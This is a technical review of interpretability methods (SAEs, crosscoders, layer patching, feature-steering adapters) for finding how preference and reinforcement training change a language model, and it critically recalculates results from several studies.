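The first three metrics in the table are normally computed on fixed text. The researcher feeds a written response to the model token by token and records the probability of each next token. The edited model always predicts from the given text, even where it would have generated something different. In free generation, by contrast, each token the model generates becomes part of its next input.

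An edit that affects one decisive token can therefore have a small effect on the scores of a fixed text and a large effect on what the model generates. If an edit lowers the log-probability of the first token in a 200-token response by 2 and changes nothing else, the average log-probability per token falls by 0.01. In the steep part of the SimPO loss, this adds at most 0.1 to the loss. But if that first token determines whether the model answers or refuses, the edited model may generate a very different response.

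Small errors can accumulate in the same way. Suppose an edit gives the model a 1% chance at each position of choosing a token that sends the response off course. The loss on fixed text rises by about 0.01 per token, but over 200 generated tokens the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%.

Measuring on fixed text can also exaggerate an effect. If an edit lowers the probability of each token in the chosen response from 0.9 to 0.7, the average log-probability drops by 0.25, more than the gap of 0.2 in the worked example. A model that always picks the most likely token would still write the same response. An edit may also raise the preference loss mainly by making a very unlikely rejected response somewhat more likely, even though the model still never writes anything like it.

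Sun and colleagues found that scores of the finished text were too unstable for locating components, and that single-token measures were too narrow to show whether an instruction continued to influence a long response. They located components with an internal measure and then checked the written output with an automatic test. This two-step approach also suits preference-tuned models. Measurements on fixed text can show that the preference loss depends on a feature, but showing that the feature affects what the model writes requires generating text with the edited model.

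## Which features separate a tuned model from its base model, and how much of the difference do they carry?

Comparing a tuned model with its base model feature by feature requires a dictionary that works on both. Training a separate SAE on each model does not provide one, because the order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, and feature 500 in one dictionary has no relation to feature 500 in another. How researchers build the shared dictionary limits which changes they can find.

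### Choosing the dictionary

Reusing an SAE trained on the base model to encode both models' activations takes the least compute, but the SAE's dictionary has no entry for a direction that fine-tuning introduced. Such a direction ends up in the reconstruction error or shows up as small changes in old features that lie near it. The add-on that Ferrao and colleagues trained also works on a fixed dictionary, so it can adjust only concepts that already have an entry.

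Researchers can instead pool activations from the base model, the tuned model and any intermediate checkpoints, and train one SAE on the pool. The SAE can then learn features for new directions if they are common enough. A direction that appears only in the last of 13 checkpoints is present in about a thirteenth of the data, and an SAE with limited capacity may leave it out. Each feature also has the same direction across all checkpoints. If training rotates a concept's direction slightly, the feature's activation falls, and the concept looks weaker than it is.

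A crosscoder is trained on two models at once. Each of its features has one activation, which the models share, and a separate direction for each model, so a concept can rotate or change in strength between them. This works even for unrelated models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then used steering to test the features that seemed relevant to differences in behaviour. Because the activation is shared, a crosscoder has no simple way to represent a concept that keeps its direction but becomes active on different inputs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call this a significant limitation because it prevents them from distinguishing a concept that training created from an old one that is now active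 on different inputs.

| Dictionary | What stays fixed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SAE from the base model | The base model's directions | Directions that training introduced |
| SAE on pooled checkpoints | One direction per feature for all checkpoints | Rotations, and changes that are rare in the pool |
| Crosscoder | One activation per feature for both models | Old concepts that become active on new inputs |

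### Old features on new inputs

The base model's dictionary describes tuned models rather well. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each, and applied them to the chat versions of the same models. They measured unexplained variance, the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction misses. Switching from web text to conversations while staying in the base model raised it by about 5%, and switching to the chat model as well added only another 2–3%. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the base-model SAEs, though they were trained on only a quarter as many tokens. Transfer can fail outright, as it did on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights changed unusually much in fine-tuning.

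The obvious explanation for good transfer is that fine-tuning barely changes the activations. To test it, Galichin and colleagues ran both versions of each model on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. On these tokens they computed

explained ratio = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

Galichin and colleagues found ratios of 0.3 to 0.7. A ratio below 1 means that the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. They also divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got 0.1 to 0.5. Each SAE kept 100 features active per token, so the two models share about 18 of their 100 active features at 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active, which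 they call feature drift.

The overlap figures probably overstate the drift somewhat. If an SAE keeps only the 100 largest activations, a tiny change can push out a feature ranked 99th, even if the concept is as present as before. The explained ratio also doesn't rule out new directions. At a ratio of 0.5, what the dictionary misses has half the squared length of the whole difference between the models, and it could include a concept that training introduced.

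Their evidence on refusals matters more for questions of dependence. They used the base model's dictionary for Gemma 2 2B to pick the 64 features most associated with harmful requests in the chat model and the 64 most associated with them in the base model. Only 5 features were in both groups. Interventions showed that the chat model's refusals depended heavily on what the chat group encodes and much less on what the base group encodes. A researcher who looked only at the base model's activations would therefore have picked mostly the wrong features from the dictionary. Even the chat group captured only part of the refusal signal, with a cosine similarity of 0.51, so this case does not show that the base model's dictionary contains everything the tuned model uses.

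### The crosscoder and its test for new features

Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to look for concepts that exist in only one of two models. Its encoder reads the activations of both models, h_base and h_chat, and computes one activation for each feature:

f_j = ReLU(e_(j,base) · h_base + e_(j,chat) · h_chat + b_j)

Two decoders then rebuild the activations separately, leaving out constant terms:

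ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j · d_(j,base)

ĥ_chat = Σ_j f_j · d_(j,chat)

If a concept exists only in the chat model, the base decoder has no use for it, and the length of d_(j,base) should fall to zero during training. The decoder-norm test therefore compares the lengths of the two directions:

Δ_j = ½ · [1 + (‖d_(j,chat)‖ − ‖d_(j,base)‖) / max(‖d_(j,chat)‖, ‖d_(j,base)‖)]

A feature whose base and chat directions are equally long scores 0.5, and one with no base direction scores 1. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if it scores at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. They call it shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, which means the shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the longer one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, instead divides the length of the base direction by the sum of both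 lengths, so a feature specific to the tuned model scores close to 0.

The original crosscoder encourages sparsity with an L1 penalty, which adds a constant times f_j · (‖d_(j,base)‖ + ‖d_(j,chat)‖) to the loss for every feature. Minder and colleagues trained such a crosscoder on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features, of which about 100 were active at a time. The test classified 3,176 features as chat-only, 1,437 as base-only and 53,569 as shared, in three well-separated groups. Most of the features classified as chat-only were also present in the base model, so that group was not a reliable inventory of what chat training had added.

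### How training produces false chat-only features

One cause is complete shrinkage. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction, with strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. The feature's activation is 1, the loss is the squared error plus 0.6 times the length of each direction, and each decoder chooses its own length:

chat: minimise (1.0 − c)² + 0.6c, which gives c = 0.7

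base: minimise (0.3 − b)² + 0.6b, which gives b = 0

The penalty subtracts 0.3 from every length, down to a minimum of zero. The true lengths would have given a score of 0.85, which is below the cut-off, but the shrunken lengths give 1. The concept is still in the base model at strength 0.3, but it is now part of that model's reconstruction error.

Latent decoupling is a different problem that can arise even when both models represent a concept equally strongly. Suppose a concept has strength 2 in both models, with directions of length 1. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature, at a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. It can also use a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are always active together, at a penalty of 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4. Both solutions reconstruct the activations equally well, so the total loss with the L1 penalty is the same for the shared feature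 as for the separate ones.

Training can even favor splitting a shared concept into two features, one for each model. For example, an apology concept might be active on letters of apology in both models, on harmful requests only in the chat model, and on customer complaints only in the base model. An accurate description needs three features, one for each kind of text. The crosscoder can get the same loss with two, one apology feature per model, which frees a place in the dictionary. The chat model's feature then counts as chat-only, although the base model represents the same concept on every letter of apology. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in their L1 crosscoder, each a chat-only and a base-only feature with almost the same direction. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts.

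### Latent scaling

To find the false features, Minder and colleagues measure how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is present in the base model's activations. They take its chat direction and look for the multiple β that best fits the base activations over many tokens:

β_base = the value of β that minimises Σ_i ‖β · f_j(x_i) · d_(j,chat) − h_base(x_i)‖²

They compute β_chat in the same way from the chat activations and take the ratio β_base/β_chat, which is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both models have equally. For a feature that is either off or active with strength 1, β is the concept's strength when present multiplied by the fraction of the feature's active tokens on which it is present. For example, if a feature is active on ten tokens, β_base is 0.3 whether the base model has the concept at strength 0.3 on all ten or at full strength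 on three.

This ratio exposes false features without identifying the cause. A shrunken concept is in the base model's reconstruction error, while a decoupled one is in its reconstruction, where other features supply it. Computing the ratio separately for the error and for the reconstruction therefore tells them apart. (For the error, they leave the tested feature out of the reconstruction, so that its own contribution counts.) In the idealised examples above, the results would be:

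| Feature | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Truly chat-only | 0 | 0 |
| Shrunken, base strength 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Decoupled, always active together | 0 | 1 |

Features overlap, so even genuine chat-only features rarely have error or reconstruction ratios of exactly zero. Minder and colleagues therefore accept a feature as chat-only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

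### Why BatchTopK training helps

BatchTopK training drops the penalty on lengths. For a batch of n inputs, it ranks activations by their value times the sum of their feature's two lengths, keeps the top n · k, and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer pushes a useful base direction towards zero, so complete shrinkage mostly disappears. The limit on activations also discourages splitting a concept between two features, because they would use two of the n · k places where one would do.

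Minder and colleagues trained a second crosscoder this way on the same Gemma models. It had only 134 chat-only features, but nearly all were genuine. The researchers repeated the comparison on other models, counting a feature as false if its overall ratio was above 0.6.

| Models compared | False among L1 features | False among BatchTopK features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67%) | 1 of 134 (1%) |
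| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (50%) | 13 of 97 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 235 of 246 (96%) | None found |
| A 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 58 of 59 (98%) | None found |

The last two rows are the most relevant to preference optimisation, which usually starts from a model that can already hold a conversation. In those rows, the BatchTopK crosscoder found no features specific to the tuned model, so it made no mistakes. Narrow training may create few new directions, as feature drift would predict, but the method also favours shared features. Suppose a shared feature reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, and a chat-only feature reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. The crosscoder selects the shared feature because its total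 reduction is 1.2. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget of active features, they found more chat-only features, but the additional ones suffered from decoupling and the number of genuine ones did not rise.

The chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder have readable labels. Some are active when a user asks about the model's own feelings, states something false, tells a joke or requests a summary, and several are related to refusal. Minder and colleagues steered two of the refusal features while the chat model answered the question "How do I make cheese?" When they steered a feature for harmful requests at its highest observed activation, the model began by declining, citing complexity and safety. When they steered a feature for stereotypes, the model objected to stereotyping, but this took five times the highest observed activation. Both times the model went on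 to talk about making cheese.

### Building a chat model out of base activations

How much of the difference between the models do such features carry? Minder and colleagues measured this with a hybrid of the two Gemma models. They ran the base model up to the middle layer, added the chat directions of a chosen set of features S, and let the chat model's remaining layers finish the computation:

h_S = h_base + Σ_(j ∈ S) f_j · d_(j,chat)

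They then computed the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and those of the real chat model, on 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model. The gap between the models is the divergence with no features added.

Replacing the whole base reconstruction with the chat reconstruction, while keeping only the base model's reconstruction error, removed 59% of the gap over full responses. Over the first nine tokens measured (tokens 2–10 of each response), it removed 78%. The two kinds of crosscoder did equally well here. The average gap over these early tokens was more than three times as large as over the full response, so they matter more than their number suggests. They often determine whether the model answers, declines or asks a question, which constrains the rest of the response.

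The norm test picked out the features responsible for the difference better in the BatchTopK crosscoder than in the L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK features that scored highest on the test and split them in half by score. Over the first nine tokens, the upper half removed 50% of the gap between the base and tuned models, and the lower half removed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the other, and sometimes worse. Ranking the same L1 features by latent scaling instead gave a result almost as good as BatchTopK's. This suggests that the L1 crosscoder had learned many of the right features, but the norm test did not separate them from the false ones.

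The reconstruction error also accounts for much of the difference. Over full responses, keeping the base reconstruction and adding only the chat model's error removed slightly more of the gap than all the features did, though it removed much less on the early tokens. Each replacement removed at least 59% of the gap over full responses. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the contributions overlap, and the 41% left by the features can't simply be attributed to the error. Still, a study of only the features would have left out a component that was just as effective over a long response.

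Much of the difference also occurs at a few token positions. Conversations given to chat models contain template tokens, which mark where each turn begins and ends, and 40% of the chat-only features were mainly active on these tokens. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the divergence was as low as with the better half of the features, or slightly lower. Base models see few of these tokens in training, so some of the gap may reflect learning when to reply as an assistant rather than which kind of reply to prefer.

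The percentages cover only differences that arise up to the middle layer, because the hybrid always uses the chat model's later layers. The experiment also tests only whether the features are sufficient, so the chat model might not need them. Comparing the base and chat models also cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of the supervised fine-tuning that usually precedes it.

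### Patching whole layers on preference pairs

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, used real preference data and patched entire layers instead of features. He ran 80 pairs of chosen and rejected responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset through Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. For each layer, he copied the tuned model's activations into the base model and measured how much the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses changed.

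The middle layers had the largest effects, and the early and late layers had little effect. As controls, Chaudhury replaced activations with random noise or with the base model's own activations, and both produced changes near zero. He also mixed base and tuned activations in different proportions, and the effect grew with the tuned share. Activations from the chosen responses raised the difference, while those from the rejected responses lowered it. He concludes that preference alignment sits in a small subspace of the middle layers.

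The results support a much weaker conclusion than this. Patching layer 9 changed the measure by 160.3 on average. In natural-log units, that multiplies the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by about 10⁶⁹. The noise control is evidence against general damage as the cause, but the paper doesn't report the two responses' log-probabilities separately or divide them by length.

The late-layer results are a bigger problem. If a patch replaces the whole residual stream after the last layer, only the conversion to logits remains, so the patched base model should prefer the chosen response about as strongly as the tuned model does. Chaudhury found little effect there, and little change when he copied base activations into the tuned model. Both results suggest that the unpatched models had nearly the same preferences on these pairs. If so, the mid-layer patches created a preference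 that neither model has by itself, perhaps because the base model's later layers respond strangely to activations from another model.

The supporting analyses also have problems. A LASSO regression, which sets most coefficients to exactly zero, predicted the patching effect on each pair from the distance between the two models' activations at every layer. Only layer 8 kept a coefficient, which Chaudhury takes as confirmation, but that coefficient is −0.18, so pairs on which the models differed more at layer 8 tended to gain less from patching. LASSO also tends to keep only one of several correlated predictors, and neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, so the zeros elsewhere do not rule those layers out. In another analysis, four principal components of layer 9 reproduced the full effect, but the paper gives their share of the variance as about 15% in one place and 0.986 in another.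 Chaudhury also describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, while a figure labels it DPO, so the experiment can't show where preference optimisation in particular acts.

### Following one dictionary through reinforcement learning

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the training themselves, so that every later change in a feature's activation came from a single stage of training. They took Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, and trained it on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same problem. They saved 13 checkpoints, pooled activations from all of them, and trained one SAE with 12,288 features for each layer they studied.

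The changes were small and gradual, and about ten features accounted for most of them. They grew towards the output, with the largest change in a feature's mean activation rising from 0.013 at layer 6 to 0.060 at layer 27, the last of the model's 28 layers (numbered from zero). The features whose mean activation rose most were active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, step boundaries and the delimiters of mathematical formulas. Those whose mean activation fell most were active on connecting text and on the people, objects and units in the problem.

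A language model can find formatting differences without an SAE. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using SAE features and, separately, a language model that described the differences. Both methods detected that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that tables appeared in 13.9% of its responses, up from 0.7%. The language model described the change as presenting information in tables, while the SAE method identified pipe and hyphen characters. The advantage of features is that researchers can intervene on them, as Du and colleagues did in both directions.

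To test whether the amplified features were sufficient, they steered the untrained model with those features' directions and scored its answers in three ways. Strict accuracy is the share of answers with the right number inside the answer markers that the reward requires. Lenient accuracy is the share with the right number, inside the markers or not. The tag rate is the share that use the markers, whether the number is right or wrong.

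| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steered, dose 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, dose 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, dose 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

At a dose of 10, the steered model matched the trained one on all three measures, but steering in random directions did not. The confidence intervals imply about 120 test problems, so the steered model's lead in strict accuracy is two problems. According to the paper's summary, steering recovers around 80% of the gain, although these figures give 114%. Either way, most of the gain in strict accuracy came from putting answers inside the markers the grader requires. The untrained model already got 27.5% of the problems right and lost credit for most of them by omitting the markers. The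 intervention was also close to the output, where adding a direction acts almost directly on the scores of particular tokens. The result shows that more formatting is enough to raise the strict score, which is less surprising than finding a concept deep in the model would be.

For the necessity test, Du and colleagues ablated a different set of features, associated with arithmetic reasoning, in the trained model. Lenient accuracy fell from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.208 to 0.117 on the harder MATH-500. Ablating random sets of the same size had almost no effect, and ablating the arithmetic features barely changed scores on tests of general knowledge and logical deduction. In one example, the ablated model still wrote orderly steps but got the numbers wrong. Supplying the same features to the untrained model raised accuracy by at most 0.06, whereas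 training raised it by about 0.34. The features stay active throughout a solution in the trained model but fade in the untrained one, and holding them at a fixed value does not reproduce the calculation.

The formatting features passed a test of sufficiency and the arithmetic features passed a test of necessity, but neither group passed both. Du and colleagues ablated some formatting features as a control, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.008. But this control set contains none of the amplified features that the paper names. The accuracy also appears to be the lenient one, which ignores the answer markers and so could hardly fall when formatting features are removed. These experiments leave untested whether the trained model's strict score depends on the features that training amplified.

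The dictionary also has weaknesses. The SAE left about 52% of the variance unexplained, far more than the dictionaries in *Feature Drift*. Du and colleagues trained it on activations at the last token of the prompt but then used it on tokens that the model generated. SAEs with other sparse designs, trained on the same activations, found amplified directions whose cosine similarity to the original ones was only about 0.30. That is well above the 0.05 expected by chance, but low enough that the identity of single features depends on which SAE is used. The reported effects of ablating the arithmetic set on GSM8K range from 0.116 to 0.37, and the paper does not reconcile them. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the same kinds of features grew, but the ablations were inconclusive.

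Evidence from outside the SAE supports the broader claim that short training mostly brings out existing abilities. Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had failed before training and solved after it. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved every one at least once, though some of these successes may be lucky guesses. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the 0.760 it reached through training. On MATH-500, the examples closed only about a third of the gap between the untrained and trained models. Longer training added something more, raising the 1.5-billion-parameter model's lenient accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408 after another 2,000 steps.

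### Correct answers and preferred answers

These results don't carry over directly to preference-tuned models, whose training rewards different things. Du and colleagues used a written rule that rewarded a response if it contained the correct number inside the required markers. Since the rule required correct formatting as well as a correct answer, the growth in formatting features is unsurprising. Preference pairs have no such rule, so training on them rewards formatting only if the people or models who compared the responses tended to choose the better-formatted one.

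The written rule also made the experiment easier to interpret. Du and colleagues could ignore the markers and count right answers, which gave them a measure of substance that formatting could not raise. A typical preference dataset has no such measure. If ablating a formatting feature makes a model favour the chosen response less, the lost preference may have been for decoration or for a structure that made a good argument easier to follow. Researchers have to separate the two themselves, for instance with minimally edited pairs that differ only in layout.

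The two kinds of training also expose the model to different text. In GRPO, the model generates the answers that the rule scores, so a feature can raise the reward only if it changes what the model writes. DPO and SimPO, in their usual form, train on a fixed set of responses, often from other models. A feature can lower their loss by helping the model tell two finished responses apart, even if the tuned model would never have written either.

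## Does a policy trained on preferences rely on style or on substance?

Ferrao and colleagues tested whether preference training relies on style or substance in two Gemma 2 models. They set up the training so that it could change the model only by raising or lowering labelled SAE features. They then undid the changes to formatting features and, separately, the changes to features related to concepts such as honesty and harm. In the smaller model, undoing the formatting changes removed more than half of the improvement in the preference loss, while undoing the others removed almost none. They conclude that stylistic presentation serves as a proxy for quality in preference optimisation.

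Their losses support much of this conclusion for the smaller model. For the larger model, the answer depends on how one counts. In both models, the features compared with style don't quite match what most people would mean by substance.

### An adapter that can only edit features

The method is called FSRL, for feature steering with reinforcement learning. The name comes from a tic-tac-toe experiment in an earlier post, *Alignment does not need to be opaque*. A reinforcement learning agent adjusted 20 hand-picked features of a Llama model and raised the model's share of draws against a perfect opponent from 12.8% to 19.2%. In one position, the agent strongly amplified a feature for the number seven, and square seven was the only move that didn't lose. Other features it adjusted had no obvious connection to the board.

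The later work replaces the game with preference pairs and opens the whole dictionary to editing. The language model stays frozen, and so does an SAE for the residual stream at layer 12. The only thing that learns is an adapter, a single layer of weights that reads the activation x and computes one number per feature:

z = W_a · x + b_a

A soft threshold turns these numbers into edits. Each feature i has a learned threshold θ_i, and

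v_i = sign(z_i) · max(|z_i| − θ_i, 0)

so a number within θ_i of zero produces no edit, and a larger one raises or lowers the feature by the amount beyond the threshold. The final version also prevents a feature from going below zero, which no SAE encoder would output. With the reconstruction error left in place, as in an ordinary ablation, the edited activation is

x′ = x + W_dec · [ReLU(f + v) − f]

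Here are three invented features, each with a threshold of 0.1:

| Feature | Activation f | Adapter's number z | Edit v | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Honesty | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Apology | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |

Ferrao and colleagues trained the adapter with the SimPO loss plus a penalty on the total size of the edits. The data came from a version of UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, scored by a reward model. The adapter's learned preferences therefore reflect that model's scores, which may differ from people's preferences. In the 2-billion-parameter model (2B from here on), the trained adapter edits an average of 95 out of about 65,000 features per token.

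Its preference loss fell from 6.99 to 2.58, and that of the 9-billion-parameter model (9B) fell from 6.09 to 2.46. Before tuning, both models had a higher loss than the 5.01 of a policy that favours neither response, because pairs on which a model strongly favours the rejected response add a large loss.

### Sorting the features by label

Sorting tens of thousands of feature labels by hand would be tedious, so Ferrao and colleagues paid about 20 dollars to have DeepSeek V3, another language model, do it. For each label, DeepSeek V3 answered yes or no to two separate questions: whether the feature concerned alignment, and whether it concerned style. The instructions defined alignment to include ethics, deception, flattery, power-seeking, harm, social bias, refusal and complex planning. Style meant punctuation, capital letters, spacing, code formatting, lists, headings, text length, repetition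 and markers of formal or informal tone.

In the dictionary for the 2B model, 15,391 features counted as style and 11,143 as alignment, with 545 in both groups. Well over half of the features were in neither group. Many of these have labels about topics and facts, because the classifier was instructed to leave out names, dates, scientific facts and particular subjects. An adapter that favoured a response for its correct chemistry would probably do so through features outside both groups. So the experiment compares formatting with moral and safety-related concepts, which is narrower than comparing style with substance.

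### What the ablation removes

The ablation sets the adapter's edits to zero for a whole group of features and leaves the model's own activations alone. In the example above, removing the style edit returns the list feature from 1.5 to 1.0, not to 0. This resembles copying a base model's feature values into a tuned model. It tests how much the policy depends on what training changed, so the frozen model keeps any punctuation features it needs to write English.

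The adapter's edits can also lower a formatting feature, in which case removing the edit raises the feature again. A high loss after removing style edits therefore means that adjusting formatting features mattered, which could include lowering some of them.

The losses were:

| Edits removed | Loss, 2B | Loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style | 5.12 | 3.21 |
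| Both groups | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| All (the untuned model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |

The groups differ in size, so Ferrao and colleagues divide each increase in loss by the number of features in the group. For the 2B model, this gives 2.54/15,391 for style and 0.05/11,143 for alignment, a ratio of about 37. For the 9B model, they report a ratio of nearly 6, but their results table gives about 5.5 and their sensitivity analysis starts from 4.83, although these should be the same number.

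Ferrao and colleagues used a sensitivity analysis to test whether the classifier's mistakes could have produced the difference. They assumed that misclassified features had no effect, so each group's whole effect came from its correctly placed features. In a hand-checked sample for the 2B model, 55.1% of the features in the alignment group belonged there, compared with 93.2% in the style group. Shrinking both groups accordingly multiplies the ratio by 0.551/0.932, which lowers it from 36.78 to 21.73. The same correction lowers the 9B model's ratio from 4.83 to 3.11. Ferrao and colleagues present the corrected ratios as worst cases.

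### Recalculating the shares

The ratio of 37 is imprecise because its denominator is calculated from an increase of 0.05, the difference between two losses rounded to two decimals. The true increase could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.06, so this rounding alone allows ratios from about 31 to 46.

Each removal can also be measured by the share of the adapter's gain that it undoes, which avoids dividing by such a small number. The paper doesn't report these shares, but they can be calculated from its losses. In the 2B model, the gain is 6.99 − 2.58 = 4.41. Removing the style edits undoes 2.54 of it, or 58%, while removing the alignment edits undoes 1%. In the 9B model, the gain is 3.63, and the corresponding shares are 21% and 6%. Even with both groups of edits removed, the 9B model keeps 55% of its gain.

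The 58% depends on the untuned loss of 6.99, and another experiment in the paper casts doubt on that number. As a baseline, Ferrao and colleagues took the average difference between the activations for chosen and rejected responses and added this fixed vector to the activation at every token. The loss was 5.69 with the vector at a tenth of its natural size and 5.64 at twice its natural size. Since the loss changes so little, it should be about 5.7 with no vector added, which is the untuned model. The loss also starts near 5.7 for a second version of the vector, built from SAE features. Perhaps the two experiments measured the loss under different conditions. If 5.7 is the right starting point, the gain is only 3.12 and removing the style edits undoes 81% of it. That would strengthen the case for style in the 2B model, but it wouldn't affect the comparison between the groups.

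### Two groups that matter more together

In both models, removing both groups costs more than the sum of the separate costs. For the 9B model, the separate costs are 0.21 and 0.75, which add up to 0.96, but removing both raises the loss by 1.64. So the effect of a group depends on whether the other one has already gone:

| Model and group | Cost when removed first | Cost when removed second | Average |
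|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, style | 2.54 | 2.82 | 2.68 |
| 2B, alignment | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 9B, style | 0.75 | 1.43 | 1.09 |
| 9B, alignment | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.55 |

These increases in loss, too, are recalculated from the published losses. The published ratios use only the first column, where the alignment edits look least important. Once the style edits are gone, removing the alignment edits from the 2B model raises the loss more than six times as much as before. Neither order of removal is better justified than the other. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley value from game theory, which splits the joint effect evenly between the two groups. The per-feature ratio then falls from 37 to about 10 in the 2B model and from about 5 to about 3 in the 9B model. Also correcting for misplaced features would lower the ratios to about 6 and 2.

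The shape of the loss can make removing both groups of edits raise the loss by more than the sum of the separate increases, even if the two groups don't back each other up inside the model. Suppose the chosen response in a pair leads by 0.8 in average log-probability, which gives a loss of 0.05, and each group of edits contributes 0.3 to that lead. Removing one group leaves a lead of 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.64, to 0.69. Removing both leaves a lead of 0.2 and raises the loss by 3.00, to 3.05. This is more than twice the sum of the separate increases, although the contributions to the lead are additive. Reporting the change in the lead would show how much of the interaction comes from the model rather than from the shape of the loss.

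### Dividing by the dictionary or by the edits

The choice of denominator matters even more. Ferrao and colleagues divide by every feature in a category, including those the adapter rarely or never edits. They found that the adapter edits a few features orders of magnitude more often than most. Adding ten thousand unedited features to a category would lower its importance per feature without changing the policy.

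An alternative is to divide each category's effect by the number of its features that the adapter edits at a typical token, estimated by multiplying the average number of edits by the category's share. The paper reports each category's share of active features. If the edits have the same shares, the adapter edits about four style features for every alignment feature in the 2B model and nearly five in the 9B model. The ratio of style to alignment effect per edit is then about 13 in the 2B model and about 0.75 in the 9B model, so by this measure the average alignment edit matters more than the average style edit in the larger model.

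The reversal needs to be confirmed. The paper contrasts the features the adapter activates with those the SAE activates, which supports this reading, but the shares could also refer to all the features active after the edits. Counting the edits by category would show which reading is correct.

| Style compared with alignment | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect, removed first | 51 | 3.6 |
| Total effect, averaged over orders | 14 | 2.0 |
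| Per feature in the dictionary, removed first | 37 | about 5 |
| Per feature in the dictionary, averaged | 10 | about 3 |
| Per edited feature at a token, removed first | 13 | 0.75 |
| Per edited feature at a token, averaged | 3.6 | 0.4 |

Total effects are the most relevant measure of what the policy as a whole relies on, because a policy can rely on style by making many small adjustments to it. Style has the larger total effect in both models. In the 2B model, the edits to style features account for most of the gain by any of these counts, and the alignment edits account for very little. In the 9B model, the style edits account for 30% of the gain and the alignment edits for 15% when averaged over orders, a much smaller gap than the per-feature ratio suggests.

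### How far to trust the groups

One of the researchers labelled 300 features per category by hand for each model, without seeing the classifier's answers. The researchers report how well these labels agree with the classifier's as a Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| Model and category | Coefficient | In the group, confirmed by hand | Belonging there by hand, found by the classifier |
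|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, alignment | 0.448 | 27 of 49 | 27 of 51 |
| 2B, style | 0.764 | 69 of 74 | 69 of 94 |
| 9B, alignment | 0.548 | 27 of 51 | 27 of 38 |
| 9B, style | 0.461 | 23 of 28 | 23 of 67 |

Ferrao and colleagues call this reliable for style in the 2B model and moderate for the rest. The last row shows a serious weakness, since the classifier found only a third of the features in the 9B model that the human annotator considered stylistic. Ablating "style" in that model therefore leaves most style edits in place. The sensitivity analysis doesn't address this, because it corrects only for features wrongly included.

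The style features that the classifier missed may explain some of the difference between the two models. If they matter as much on average as the ones it found, and the effects add, removing all style edits from the 9B model would raise the loss by 0.75 × 67/23, or about 2.2, which is 60% of the gain. This extrapolation is crude, but it shows that the 21% is compatible with heavy reliance on formatting. It could equally be compatible with much less reliance, if the classifier caught the obvious formatting features and those were the ones that mattered.

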